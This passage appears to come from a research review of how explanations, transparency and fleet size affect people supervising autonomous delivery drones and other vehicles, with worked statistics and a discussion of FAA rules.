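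That null result doesn't show that contrasts are useless either. When people rated whether the explanation had improved their understanding, those who saw contrasts averaged 0.50 points higher than those with the adaptive filter alone. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.10 to 1.10, so contrasts could have slightly lowered the ratings or raised them by more than a point, a large difference on a five-point scale.

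Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues suggest in a short summary of the study, *A Human-Agent Architecture for Explanation Formulation*, that designers can use contrasts without risking harm to understanding. The data make serious harm unlikely on most questions, but for the question of whether the last sequence had enough detail, the confidence interval included drops as large as 0.67 points.

The adaptive filter may have hidden some of the effect of contrasts, because it can remove them when there are many messages. In the busiest video, the two groups with this filter may therefore have seen much the same text, which would explain why they gave almost identical answers about the text's level of detail.

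Even the group with contrasts gave an average score of 2.63, below the neutral score of 3, to the statement that ten drones were not too many to follow. These participants had no decisions to make. Better messages reduced the feeling of overload but didn't remove it.

### No clear effect on trust

The questions about trust covered confidence, predictability, reliability, efficiency and wariness. No two groups differed significantly on any of them. Predictability came closest, averaging 3.67 for the adaptive filter alone and 3.20 for the adaptive filter with contrasts (p = 0.057). If this difference is real, the wording may be responsible, since "Drone 7 is going to Package 2 instead of Package 1" draws attention to a change of plan that "Drone 7 is going to Package 2" leaves out.

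Mualla and colleagues suggest that trust takes longer to develop than a typical study allows, and that researchers should measure it repeatedly. They also suggest that very short explanations might reduce trust. A rise in trust would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the problems they list, such as low batteries and damaged packages, don't include false messages that participants should have distrusted.

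### Counting packages and problems

As well as rating themselves, participants in the 2021 study estimated how many packages the drones had delivered and how many problems had occurred across all the videos.

| | Correct number | Static filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter with contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered (average estimate) | 30 | 15.0 | 20.1 | 24.1 |
| Problems (average estimate) | 12 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

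The paper doesn't report a significance test for these estimates, but its figures are enough for a rough one. It gives each group's average estimate and mean squared error, from which the spread of the answers follows:

Variance = mean squared error − (average estimate − correct number)²

The group with contrasts reported an average of 4.6 more problems than the static-filter group. This difference is about five times the standard error, the typical amount by which such a difference varies by chance, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The group with contrasts also reported 1.8 more problems than the group with the adaptive filter alone, but that difference is only about one and a half standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The package estimates follow the same pattern, with differences of about 4.6 and 1.9 standard errors. As with the ratings, the full combination did better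 than the static filter, but the separate contribution of contrasts is uncertain.

A count measures what people noticed and remembered, which corresponds roughly to perception, the first level of situation awareness. Someone could count all 12 problems without knowing why any of them occurred. The display also affects the count directly, because viewers have one fewer problem to count when a static filter drops a message about a damaged package.

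Mualla and colleagues conclude that participants tended to overestimate their understanding, because every group's average count was too low. The low counts don't show this, since a rating of 4 out of 5 for understanding doesn't correspond to any particular number of packages. A more worrying result for a delivery company is that people with the best display and no other task reported only about eight of the 12 problems on average.

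### Choosing between two imperfect pilots

COGLE, short for Common Ground Learning and Explanation, gave participants a harder task. In its simulation, drones carry supplies to field units in the mountains. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes missions whose risks depend on the terrain, the flight decisions and the goals. Two AI pilots each control a drone, and participants decide which drone is better for each mission. Both pilots are imperfect and neither is better on every mission, so participants who don't understand them can't get every answer right by always choosing the same one.

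According to *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022), the system uses deep reinforcement learning. COGLE therefore can't take its reasons from written plans. Instead, it gives three kinds of explanation. The examples in this table are invented.

| Explanation | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "What" | What each drone does on the mission | "Drone A flies over the ridge. Drone B flies around it." |
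| "Why" | Which competencies account for the difference | "Drone B is better at avoiding high ground." |
| "Where" | Where the risks are, marked on a map | A red patch where Drone A's route passes close to a cliff |

Stefik and colleagues worked out what each pilot is good at by using counterfactual experiments, which test what would have happened if part of the situation had been different. Suppose a field unit is camped among trees behind a ridge. Drone A usually fails to deliver there and Drone B usually succeeds, but either the ridge or the trees could be the reason. The software could run the mission ten times as it is, ten times without the ridge, and ten times without the trees.

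| Simulated mission | Drone A's successes | Drone B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge and trees | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Trees only | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Ridge only | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Removing the ridge solves Drone A's problem, while removing the trees makes no difference. The software can therefore explain that Drone B is better for this mission because it can handle ridges.

This sort of explanation describes a pilot's abilities rather than its reasons for choosing a route, which may be more useful to an operator assigning jobs. Knowing that Drone 7 handles gusts badly would help the operator choose a drone for the next windy delivery, but knowing why it turned left this morning might not.

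Stefik and colleagues ran a user study on model induction, or working out from examples how a system behaves, to test whether people could learn to pick the better drone themselves. Explanations given after the decision had only a small effect on this ability. Participants still couldn't weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots could. The abstract doesn't give a figure for the effect or the number of participants, so the result is hard to compare with others.

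A small effect is not surprising when many factors combine. Suppose a mission has six features that can each be present or absent, such as a ridge, trees or a heavy load. There are 64 possible combinations, and someone who has seen 12 missions has seen at most 12 of them. If each feature always had the same effect, six good lessons, one for each feature, might be enough. But if a ridge matters only when the load is heavy, a lesson from a flight with a light load could lead to the wrong choice on a flight with a heavy one.

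### Explaining before the decision

Stefik and colleagues suggest that explanations would be more useful before the decision, when a person could use them to choose a drone. They present this as a later reflection on the project, not as a result of their user study. The 2022 review of deep reinforcement learning calls COGLE's pre-decision explanations especially beneficial, which makes the suggestion sound like an experimental finding.

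The suggestion is plausible because an operator who reads "Drone 5 handles gusts better than Drone 7" just before assigning a package to a windy hilltop can use the information at once. An operator who reads it after the decision would have to remember it, recognise the next mission where it applied, and combine it with the other relevant factors. In Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment with indoor delivery robots, people could see the explanations while they judged each route, and the benefit was large. However, the tasks were too different from those in the drone experiments to attribute the larger benefit to timing.

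Giving explanations earlier would also change what the experiment measured. In the original study, a correct choice was a sign that the participant had learned something about the pilots. If the screen showed an explanation favouring one drone, a participant could choose correctly just by following it.

Suppose the explanation favours the right drone in 80% of missions. Someone who always follows it scores 80%. Someone more discerning catches half of the wrong explanations but also rejects 10% of the right ones, and so scores:

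(0.80 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 0.50) = 0.82

The overall scores are almost the same, even though one person catches half the errors and the other catches none. Experimenters would need to report results separately for right and wrong explanations. They could also end with missions without explanations, to see whether people had learned anything or had come to depend on the messages.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft came closer to this arrangement in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. They varied transparency in an experiment where people decided whether to accept advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send.

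Better explanations can't help much if every available drone is poorly suited to the mission. The COGLE project also included a proof-of-concept demonstration that automatically combined knowledge from several imperfect AIs to find better solutions than any of them had found alone. Improving the AI pilots this way might help a delivery company more than teaching operators to choose between them.

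### Feeling that you understand

The HAExA participants reported better understanding with better messages, while the COGLE participants became only slightly better at choosing a drone. Both results can be right, because a message can explain one event without helping anyone predict another. For example, "Drone 7 is going to Package 2 instead of Package 1 because Drone 3 has delivered Package 1" explains Drone 7's destination well. But predicting which drone will take Package 3 requires knowing how the fleet weighs distance, battery charge and other jobs, which the message doesn't explain.

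Watching also gives people few chances to discover they are wrong. An operator who misunderstands a job swap might send another drone to collect a package that has already gone, and see it arrive at an empty stand. HAExA participants couldn't send a drone anywhere, so their mistakes had no visible consequences. COGLE participants, by contrast, had to choose between two drones and could choose wrongly.

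HAExA's questionnaires asked how well people understood "the simulation tool", so a participant could reasonably give a high rating for knowing what the icons meant and how deliveries worked, even without being able to say why a particular drone had turned. Each participant also saw only one version of the messages, so nobody could compare versions.

People can also underrate their own understanding of a system. Mualla and colleagues describe an experiment by Madumal and colleagues in which people watched a program play a video game. Causal explanations made people significantly better at predicting what the program would do, but didn't significantly raise their ratings of their own understanding. A company that relied on those ratings would have rejected useful explanations.

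More recent evidence suggests that self-ratings are least informative when explanations are flawed. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. Each graph had a highlighted section that was supposed to show which part the AI had used. The highlight matched the true section completely for some participants and overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55% for others. Everyone made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 without.

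People predicted less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100% overlap. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues also found that people who rated their understanding highly made better predictions only when the highlighting was completely correct.

This was an exploratory analysis of a task without drones, but it suggests a problem for any company that surveys operators about its messages. The answers may be a good guide to how well operators can predict the software only if the messages give its real reasons. If a language model sometimes wrongly gives a headwind as the reason for a job swap, operators who feel well informed may be no better at predicting the next swap than those who feel lost.

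Accurate predictions don't always show that a person understands how a system makes decisions. Some participants in Baer and colleagues' study predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked how it made them. An operator might similarly believe that Drone 7 turns back because its package is heavy, when the real cause is a strong headwind. If heavy orders usually arrive on windy evenings, the operator's predictions will usually be right, but they will be wrong when the drone carries a heavy package in calm weather.

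Since each measure can mislead, a better experiment would use several. This table shows how one could apply them to Drone 7's turn.

| Measure | Question for the participant | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How well do you understand why Drone 7 turned? | A fluent message can create a feeling of understanding |
| Recall | How many drones turned back? | A display with more messages gives people more to count |
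| Prediction | Which package will Drone 7 collect next? | A wrong theory can give the right answer |
| Intervention | What command, if any, would you give now? | Doing nothing can be right by luck |

Adding the last two measures would require only small changes to HAExA's videos. The experimenters could pause the video at each of the 12 problems and ask participants what the drone would do next and whether they would intervene. Each participant would then provide 12 predictions and 12 decisions, along with the ratings.

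Later work on delivery drones includes *A Decentralized Multilevel Agent Based Explainable Model for Fleet Management* (Tchappi, Mboula and colleagues, 2022), which addresses how to explain a fleet without overwhelming people. In another later study, Woziwodzki, Obaid and colleagues used augmented reality, which adds computer images to a view of the real world, to study how package recipients felt about guiding an uncertain drone to a safe drop-off spot with hand gestures. A recipient standing in the yard can see whether an object on the grass is a toy or an animal, but an operator without a camera feed can't, so it may sometimes be more useful to send a drone's request for help to the customer than to the operator.

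## Experiments with people supervising other autonomous vehicles

People who watched HAExA's simulated deliveries never had to decide whether a drone's message was true. In some other experiments, machines report things that aren't there or recommend the wrong plan, so researchers can count how many errors people catch. Most of these experiments involve search drones, military vehicles or self-driving cars.

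### Two drones reporting at once

Before their main experiment, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed recordings of search drones to 26 students. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students couldn't understand or check them all. The researchers then added a short label beside each drone on the map, giving the event and the drone's response. A larger box with details and camera images would appear only when the drone had low confidence in its decision.

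The researchers tested the new screen on 78 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and on seven experts with one to five years of drone experience. Each worker watched one of five videos, which were about 90 seconds long, and each expert watched all five. After a drone explained its actions, the researchers froze the video and asked the participants what was happening. They also measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental effort, time pressure and frustration. The table gives the workers' results.

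| What the drones reported | Was it true? | Questions about the mission answered correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | No | 23% | 66 |
| Mist | Yes | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| Mist and a person, with brief explanations | Only the person | 39.5% | 86 |
| Mist and a person, with detailed explanations | Only the person | 32% | 84.5 |
| A failed command and a change of route | Yes, both | 49% | 74 |

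Of the workers given brief explanations, 64% understood both of the simultaneous events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that designers should leave out operational details when several drones have something to report. The evidence for this is weak. Even if the 78 workers had been split evenly between these two videos, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance, and the real groups were smaller.

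Perceived workload was almost the same with brief and detailed explanations. It was lower in the last video, which also had two events but didn't require people to look back and forth between the map and the camera views. Putting the evidence beside the message may therefore reduce workload more than shortening the message.

A worker could also count as understanding both events while wrongly believing there was mist. Similarly, a delivery operator could correctly report that Drone 7 is returning because of a low battery reading without knowing that its gauge is broken.

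On average, workers correctly recalled about four details, whether the information came from one drone or two. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information. "Returning to base, battery 24%, was full at takeoff six minutes ago" already contains four: the action, the reading, the earlier charge and the time since takeoff. If the limit applies to everything on the screen, a second message from Drone 4 would make the operator forget some of them.

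### Did explanations cause the errors?

Five of the seven experts accepted the drone's false report that it had detected a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse, partly because workers scored much lower when the drone was wrong than when it was right. But everyone in the experiment saw explanations, and people who saw only the drone's camera view and its change of course might have made the same mistake.

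The false report was also hard to check. Ten of the workers' 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in the camera views concerned this video. About 81% of those who watched it had looked at the camera view or said they wanted to. Many of them therefore seem to have looked for evidence but been unable to interpret it, rather than overlooked it.

The rule for showing details may have contributed to other errors. In the video with brief explanations, the drone was confident about the nonexistent mist, so the screen left out the box of supporting images. Only two of the seven experts caught the mistake. Drone 7 would be just as confident about a reading from a broken gauge, so a system that shows evidence only when the drone is uncertain would not help the operator check that reading.

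In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with experience of AI or machine learning to check 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw the software's conclusions without its reasons. Researchers need such a group to find out whether explanations increase automation bias.

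One group saw only the software's verdict. Another also had a dashboard showing which data had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The third group could ask a chatbot about the same analyses. Everyone answered twice. Between the two answers, the first group saw the verdict again and the other two used the explanations.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
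| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Decided correctly | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time, so the chatbot group did barely better than blind agreement. If each decision was a yes or no to the verdict, we can also use the first two rows to work out which kinds of decision changed. Agreeing in 89% of cases means accepting 17.8 of the 20 verdicts, and 71% accuracy means 14.2 correct decisions. On that assumption, people must have accepted about 13.0 of the 14 right verdicts and 4.8 of the six wrong ones.

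The same calculation gives 13.0 right verdicts and 4.2 wrong ones for the dashboard, compared with 10.6 and 4.2 for the verdict alone. The explanations mostly helped people accept correct verdicts, but neither kind helped them reject wrong ones. The bottom row of the table is more worrying, though it covers only alerts where the software was wrong and the person's first answer was right, at most six per person.

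The study by Nguyen and colleagues therefore better supports Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's concern than the search-drone experiment does. An operator who already doubts Drone 7's gauge might stop doubting it after a fluent answer from a chatbot. The chatbot in the study used Llama 3.1, which is now an old model. A newer model might explain its uncertainty better but might also be more persuasive.

### Showing more of the machine's reasoning

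Most experiments on transparency compare displays that reveal different amounts of the machine's reasoning. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked people to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays of increasing transparency.

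In three of every eight missions, the software's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. As transparency increased, people performed better without taking longer or having a higher workload. They also trusted the software more and found it easier to use.

As in the example of the closed school, seeing the software's reasoning helps because the operator has information the software lacks. If the battery gauge is broken, the operator may have no such information unless the display provides it.

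Tatasciore and colleagues later found that high transparency improved every outcome they measured. People accepted correct advice more often and were better at telling it from incorrect advice. They also made correct decisions faster, reported lower workload, and rated the system higher for trust and usability. Telling people how confident the software was did not make their decisions more accurate. A label such as "87% confident" on Drone 7's message may therefore be less useful than the reading behind it.

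Transparency usually has a moderate benefit. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that it improved accuracy by 0.43 standard deviations in earlier experiments by the same researchers, a small to medium effect. That study tests, over 150 missions, whether people should choose what information they see. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) compares a display of the software's reasoning with one that also shows projected outcomes. It leaves out the lowest level of transparency because that level had consistently led to poor results. For a delivery company, giving some reason is therefore safer than giving none, but the value of each further detail is less certain.

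### Accuracy, speed and workload

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments. In one where people evaluated proposed plans, greater transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections. This is more encouraging than the result for cyberattack alerts, where the gain came almost entirely from accepting correct verdicts. Two other experiments found higher overall accuracy, which can rise even when people miss more errors, if they also accept more correct advice.

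Greater transparency had mixed effects on speed. It helped people start evasive manoeuvres sooner when drones met hazards, and check plans faster in a mission combining helicopters and drones. It made little difference to response time in an experiment on defending a base with unmanned vehicles, and in another experiment people responded more slowly. A slower response isn't necessarily worse if the operator uses the time to catch a mistake, so researchers need to report speed and accuracy together.

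Workload increased in only two of the experiments, and stayed the same or decreased in the others that reported it. In one of the two, eye-tracking showed that people looked at the more detailed display for longer at a time. In the other, people reported more physical effort, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

The results for situation awareness were also mixed. In some experiments, showing a drone's previous, current and projected flight path improved it. Another experiment found an improvement when researchers tested what people knew about the situation, but not when people rated their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the ratings may mainly measure confidence.

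### When more information did not help

Three experiments in a nuclear control room show that the same people can benefit from one kind of transparency but not another. Skraaning and Jamieson ran the experiments, reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, with licensed operators. In the first two, the screen displayed the automation's activity next to the component it controlled. Operators reported lower workload, and this kind of display also helped them respond faster and detect more problems.

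The third experiment tested an automated agent that ran the whole plant, with separate displays for its past and current activities. Those displays brought no clear benefit when something went wrong. Operators detected fewer deviations and checked less of the system's information. They may have spent time watching the agent instead of the plant. A long list of Drone 7's decisions in a separate window could likewise distract an operator from the map.

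Giving a reason did help in the second experiment, where spoken messages improved operators' ratings of their own awareness only if the messages included both what had failed and why. But in an experiment with a small robot, adding that a turn was meant to avoid a collision didn't improve awareness, probably because the message already said that the robot was turning away from an obstacle.

The effect of transparency on trust can also depend on the robot's task. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports that greater transparency increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, finds that explanations improve understanding more consistently than trust.

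Researchers also disagree about whether to explain a single decision or the general rule behind it. *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024) compared the two with 40 people supervising a simulated firefighting robot. The robot left a decision to the person when it rated the decision's moral sensitivity above a threshold. One group saw how the current conditions had affected the rating, and the other saw how often similar conditions put the rating above or below the threshold.

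Trust and satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups, but with 20 people in each, the study could reliably detect only a large difference. Some of the general rules were also poor explanations. One message handed a decision over to the person and added that the rating was above the threshold in only 31% of similar cases. A drone operator would likewise learn little from being told that a drone is turning back because drones turn back in 31% of similar winds.

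### When to give a reason

The robot in Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, gives a reason only when its value to the person is greater than the cost of the interruption. The software estimates this value from two differences. One, D, is the difference between the reward the person expects from the old plan and the reward the robot expects from the new one. The other, T, is the difference between the old and new paths. The value is the largest of three numbers:

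Value = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

Designers choose the weights α, β, γ and κ and the penalty for an interruption. The system can send a message when the new plan is expected to give a much better result, when the path looks very different, or when smaller differences of both kinds add up.

Differences between the two paths add more to T when they are closer to the person. Each place on only one of the paths adds a discount factor raised to the power of its distance. Suppose the factor is 0.5 and a new route differs from the old one at points one, two and three miles away. T is then 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. If the differences were five, six and seven miles away, T would be about 0.055. A delivery operator is not travelling with Drone 7, so the software would need to measure distance from the drone, or the time until it turned.

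To test the timing, Luebbers and colleagues showed ten graduate students videos of a treasure-hunting game in which drones guide a player through a maze. In each 21-turn video, the drones justified their advice every turn, every fourth turn, or when the formula called for it. The students rated from 1 to 5 how useful a justification would be at each of these turns.

| Timing | Number of justifications | Average usefulness |
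|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
| Every fourth turn | 5 | 2.74 |
| When the formula called for it | 5 | 4.16 |

The last two methods gave the same number of justifications, so the higher rating came from better timing. This supports explaining Drone 7's job swap when its route changes instead of sending a report every few minutes. But the students specialised in robotics and human-computer interaction, and they watched someone else play. Their ratings don't show whether better timing leads to better decisions.

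### Advance notice before taking control

In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021) studied people who had to act as soon as they received a message. In a driving simulator, 23 people played a number game on a tablet while the car drove itself. When they heard a beep, they had 15 seconds to take over before the car reached a construction zone where another vehicle was causing a hazard.

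Each person tried four kinds of warning. They rated time pressure on a 20-point scale and ranked the warnings from best (1) to worst (4).

| Warning | Average time pressure | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 6.57 | 4 |
| Notice 15 seconds before the beep | 2.48 | 2 |
| Explanation after the beep | 5.53 | 3 |
| Notice and explanation before the beep | 5.35 | 1 |

Thirteen people ranked early warning with an explanation first, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. People significantly preferred early warning, with or without an explanation, to an explanation after the beep. The difference between the two kinds of early warning was not significant, so the study supports warning people early more strongly than it supports giving them a reason.

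Notice without an explanation produced by far the lowest time pressure. Eight people said that notice with an explanation took too long or contained too much information. One of the explanations is 35 words long in the English translation and would take 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute, almost as long as the driver had to take control. One participant who heard the explanation after the beep forgot about taking over because the explanation distracted them.

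Wiehr and colleagues don't report whether any of the warnings helped people drive more safely. They cite an earlier study in which early explanations of a suitable manoeuvre led to faster responses and left drivers more time before a potential collision. The content of an explanation may therefore matter as much as its timing. An operator can act on "Prepare the backup pad because Drone 7 may divert in two minutes", and the details of the headwind can follow.

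The researchers planned to test 48 people but tested fewer than half that number because the coronavirus pandemic closed the university. All the participants were in their twenties. They tried each kind of warning only once, so some of their preferences may have come from the particular hazard they encountered.

### Reasons that people follow

Luebbers and colleagues also tested what a justification should contain. They analysed data from 91 people who played the treasure game themselves. Some saw the expected results of the old and new advice, such as how many treasures each path would yield. Others saw the probabilities of finding treasure at different places on the map. A third group got advice without justifications.

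| | Expected results | Probability map | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

People who saw the expected results found the most treasure and moved fastest, although they trusted the drones less than people who saw the map did. Workload did not differ significantly.

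However, the drones gave good advice, so people usually did better by following it. Luebbers and colleagues warn that the same persuasive messages could do harm if the advice were poor. They recommend giving people the expected results when the robot is more competent than the person, and evidence about the surroundings when the person is more competent. The experiment didn't test this recommendation with poor advice.

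A delivery operator can't always tell when to trust the drone's software. Drone 7's software may be excellent at choosing a route but unable to detect a broken gauge. If the gauge is broken, the message "Returning now avoids an 80% chance of running out of power" would still make the operator likely to obey, whereas showing the charge at takeoff would give the operator a reason to doubt the message. Explanations that state expected results may suit routine job swaps, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, better than decisions that depend on a single sensor.

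Winikoff compared contrastive explanations with full ones, and the final analysis included 104 people. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with either contrastive explanations, full explanations, or none. With contrastive explanations, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with between 3.0 and 3.2 for both with full explanations. Both differences were significant.

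The group without explanations gave medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from those of either other group. In two of the six scenarios, people with full explanations were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people with none. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce confidence. They also give people more reasons to disagree with, as happened when air traffic controllers saw which aircraft a program considered relevant.

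The machines in Winikoff's scenarios were trustworthy, so greater trust was a good result. The study supports removing irrelevant reasons from a true message about a job swap, but it doesn't show whether shortening messages would help an operator reject false ones.

### Five, ten and fifteen drones

Even a good message competes for attention with everything else on the screen. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used six experienced drone pilots to test how fleet size affects supervision. The pilots wore headsets that showed simulated drones inspecting buildings in a miniature three-dimensional city. They could redirect a drone or fly it by hand, and had to deal with problems such as a drone losing its satellite position.

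Each pilot supervised groups of five, ten and 15 drones, for seven minutes per group. The researchers paused the simulation three times and hid the display to test what the pilots knew. Awareness scores range from 0 to 1, and workload scores from 1 to 10.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
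| Workload | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while staying aware of the situation. Yet most of the drop in pilots' awareness of the drones' status happened between five and ten drones. Their scores for knowing why drones had stopped fell from 0.88 to 0.56. Operators may be able to get the work done with ten drones, but without knowing what each one is doing.

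The drop in points inspected per drone is harder to interpret. Multiplying by the number of drones gives totals of about 198, 382 and 482 points for the three fleet sizes. The buildings had only 532 points, so the largest fleet may have inspected fewer per drone partly because there were few left to inspect. The drop therefore doesn't show that 15 drones were too many for the pilots.

Pilots also supervised differently when they had more drones. Several stopped trying to improve the drones' routes and mostly responded to alerts. One would take manual control only when the autopilot couldn't solve a problem. Another, however, planned routes in advance to avoid trouble when supervising 15 drones. Pilots suggested showing the drones' plans before takeoff and grouping drones by building, so that pilots would know where to look.

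An operator who relies mainly on alerts would be especially likely to miss a gauge that wrongly reads full, because the false reading triggers no alert. Xu and colleagues found when awareness declined, but they did not compare explanations, so we cannot infer from their results which messages would restore it.

### How well these results apply to deliveries

Experiments where people choose between two plans apply most directly to decisions that a delivery system leaves to the operator, such as choosing a landing pad. They apply less well to a job swap that Drone 7 has already made, because the operator has to notice the swap before judging it, as in the search-drone experiment. Checking cyberattack alerts after an incident is more like reviewing the day's flights than supervising them.

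Experimenters also include far more errors than an operator would normally see. The recommendations were wrong in 37.5% of missions in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, and 30% of the verdicts about cyberattacks were wrong. If one in 1,000 delivery messages were false and an operator got 50 messages a shift, the operator would see a false one about every 20 shifts. After weeks of true messages, the operator would probably be less alert to an error than someone who had just seen several in an hour. Experiments may therefore overestimate how often delivery operators would catch a false message.

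Most of the evidence comes from people without relevant experience. Twelve of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used non-experts, often students. Experience may help with some parts of the job more than others. In the search-drone video with brief explanations, six of the seven experts noticed both drones' actions, compared with 64% of the crowd workers. But in the other video, most of the experts accepted the false report that a person had been found. Training could therefore help delivery operators understand a screen more quickly without making them much more likely to question what it shows.

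Time pressure also varies between delivery problems. Drone 7 may take three minutes to fly home, so its operator has longer to read an explanation than the drivers had to take control of their cars. But if three drones need help at once, each may get less than a minute of the operator's attention. A failing motor leaves even less time, so a warning about it should begin with what the operator needs to do. The operator can read a comparison of possible routes, or question a chatbot, once the drones are safe.

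## Delivery operations and accident reports

A delivery pilot now watches at most about ten drones. In the FleetScape experiment, pilots with fleets of that size often no longer knew why a drone had stopped. Company statements outline delivery pilots' ordinary work, and accident investigators have described a few cases in which it went wrong.

### What delivery pilots do now

Trevor Wischnewsky, the Flytrex pilot who brought a drone back out of the wind, does a job that Newsroom America compares to air traffic control. He works in an operations centre, using data from GPS, lasers and other sensors. His drones serve customers within three miles, and weather is the most common hazard. Flytrex requires its pilots to hold a drone pilot's certificate and complete a course lasting several weeks, so that they can take over a drone if necessary.

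A pilot supervising several drones may have little time for each flight. According to CBS News' *Delivery expansion for North Texas drone food delivery company*, Flytrex drones fly at up to 34 miles per hour. At that speed, a round trip to a customer three miles away would take nearly 11 minutes, or perhaps 12 with the delivery. If one pilot always had ten drones in the air on such trips, one would land and another take off every 72 seconds, so the pilot could give each flight only that much attention in total. Shorter trips would leave less time. Checking a doubtful battery message for two minutes would use up the time for that flight and most of the next.

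Flytrex once had one person for each drone. The Lowdown (2019), reposting a *Wall Street Journal* article, quotes Yariv Bash, then Flytrex's chief executive, who expected one person to manage a dozen drones eventually. He also thought a human would have to pay attention to each drone for its whole flight for at least another decade. Seven years later, the company is close to a dozen drones per person. Nobody can watch ten drones continuously, so his second expectation has held only if having a drone on the screen counts as paying attention to it.

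A company interviewed in Aerospace America also has one pilot for up to ten delivery drones. Blanks gives no number for Wing, but says its pilots oversee several flights at once across whole service areas and that individual flights need no human interaction. A normal Wing flight therefore takes almost no interaction time, so the number of drones one pilot can oversee (the fan-out) depends on how often abnormal events happen and how many happen at once. These figures describe working practice, not legal limits. A company may be allowed to assign a pilot more drones than it does, and may assign fewer on a windy day.

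Pilots also share airspace with other companies' drones. *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a company press release published by sUAS News, reports that nearly 10,000 flights a month, or more than 300 a day, overlap with those of other operators. Software coordinates these flights automatically because there are too many for pilots to negotiate by telephone. This coordination can also surprise operators in a new way. If Drone 7 waits for another company's drone to cross its route, Drone 7's records may not show why the other drone was flying there, and the operator can get a full explanation only if the companies share more than coordinates.

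When the weather is too bad to fly, a Flytrex employee delivers the order on the ground. The supervisor therefore has an easy alternative to flying, which a search crew doesn't have. A pilot who doubts a forecast or a battery gauge can keep the drone on its pad, and the order will arrive late.

### Who answers for the flight

In the United States, most small commercial drones fly under rules called Part 107. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* explains that these rules make the remote pilot responsible for compliance and generally require the drone to stay within the pilot's sight. Companies that want to fly farther need individual waivers, which are hard to get. Some delivery companies operate under different rules. Amazon's drones in Arizona, for example, fly as cargo aircraft under Part 135, which also covers small charter airlines, with an exemption from the Federal Aviation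 Administration (FAA).

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. It would authorise organisations, which would be responsible for safety management, maintenance, flight oversight and technical safeguards. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to open up deliveries and emergency work if the FAA gets the safety architecture right.

Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December 2026 that the rule was still under federal review. The White House office that checks new regulations had received it on 10 July and had until 7 December to finish its review. The rule's terms could still change before publication.

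Moving responsibility from the pilot to the organisation could change what happens to a supervisor after an accident. If the pilot is responsible, an investigator will probably begin with what the pilot should have noticed, whereas a responsible company has to explain why it gave that pilot ten drones and a screen without an alarm. This would make it harder to use the pilot as a moral crumple zone, but it would not put an alarm on the screen. That would require the final rule, or the standards that go with it, to specify which conditions must trigger an alert and what the person who receives it must be able to do.

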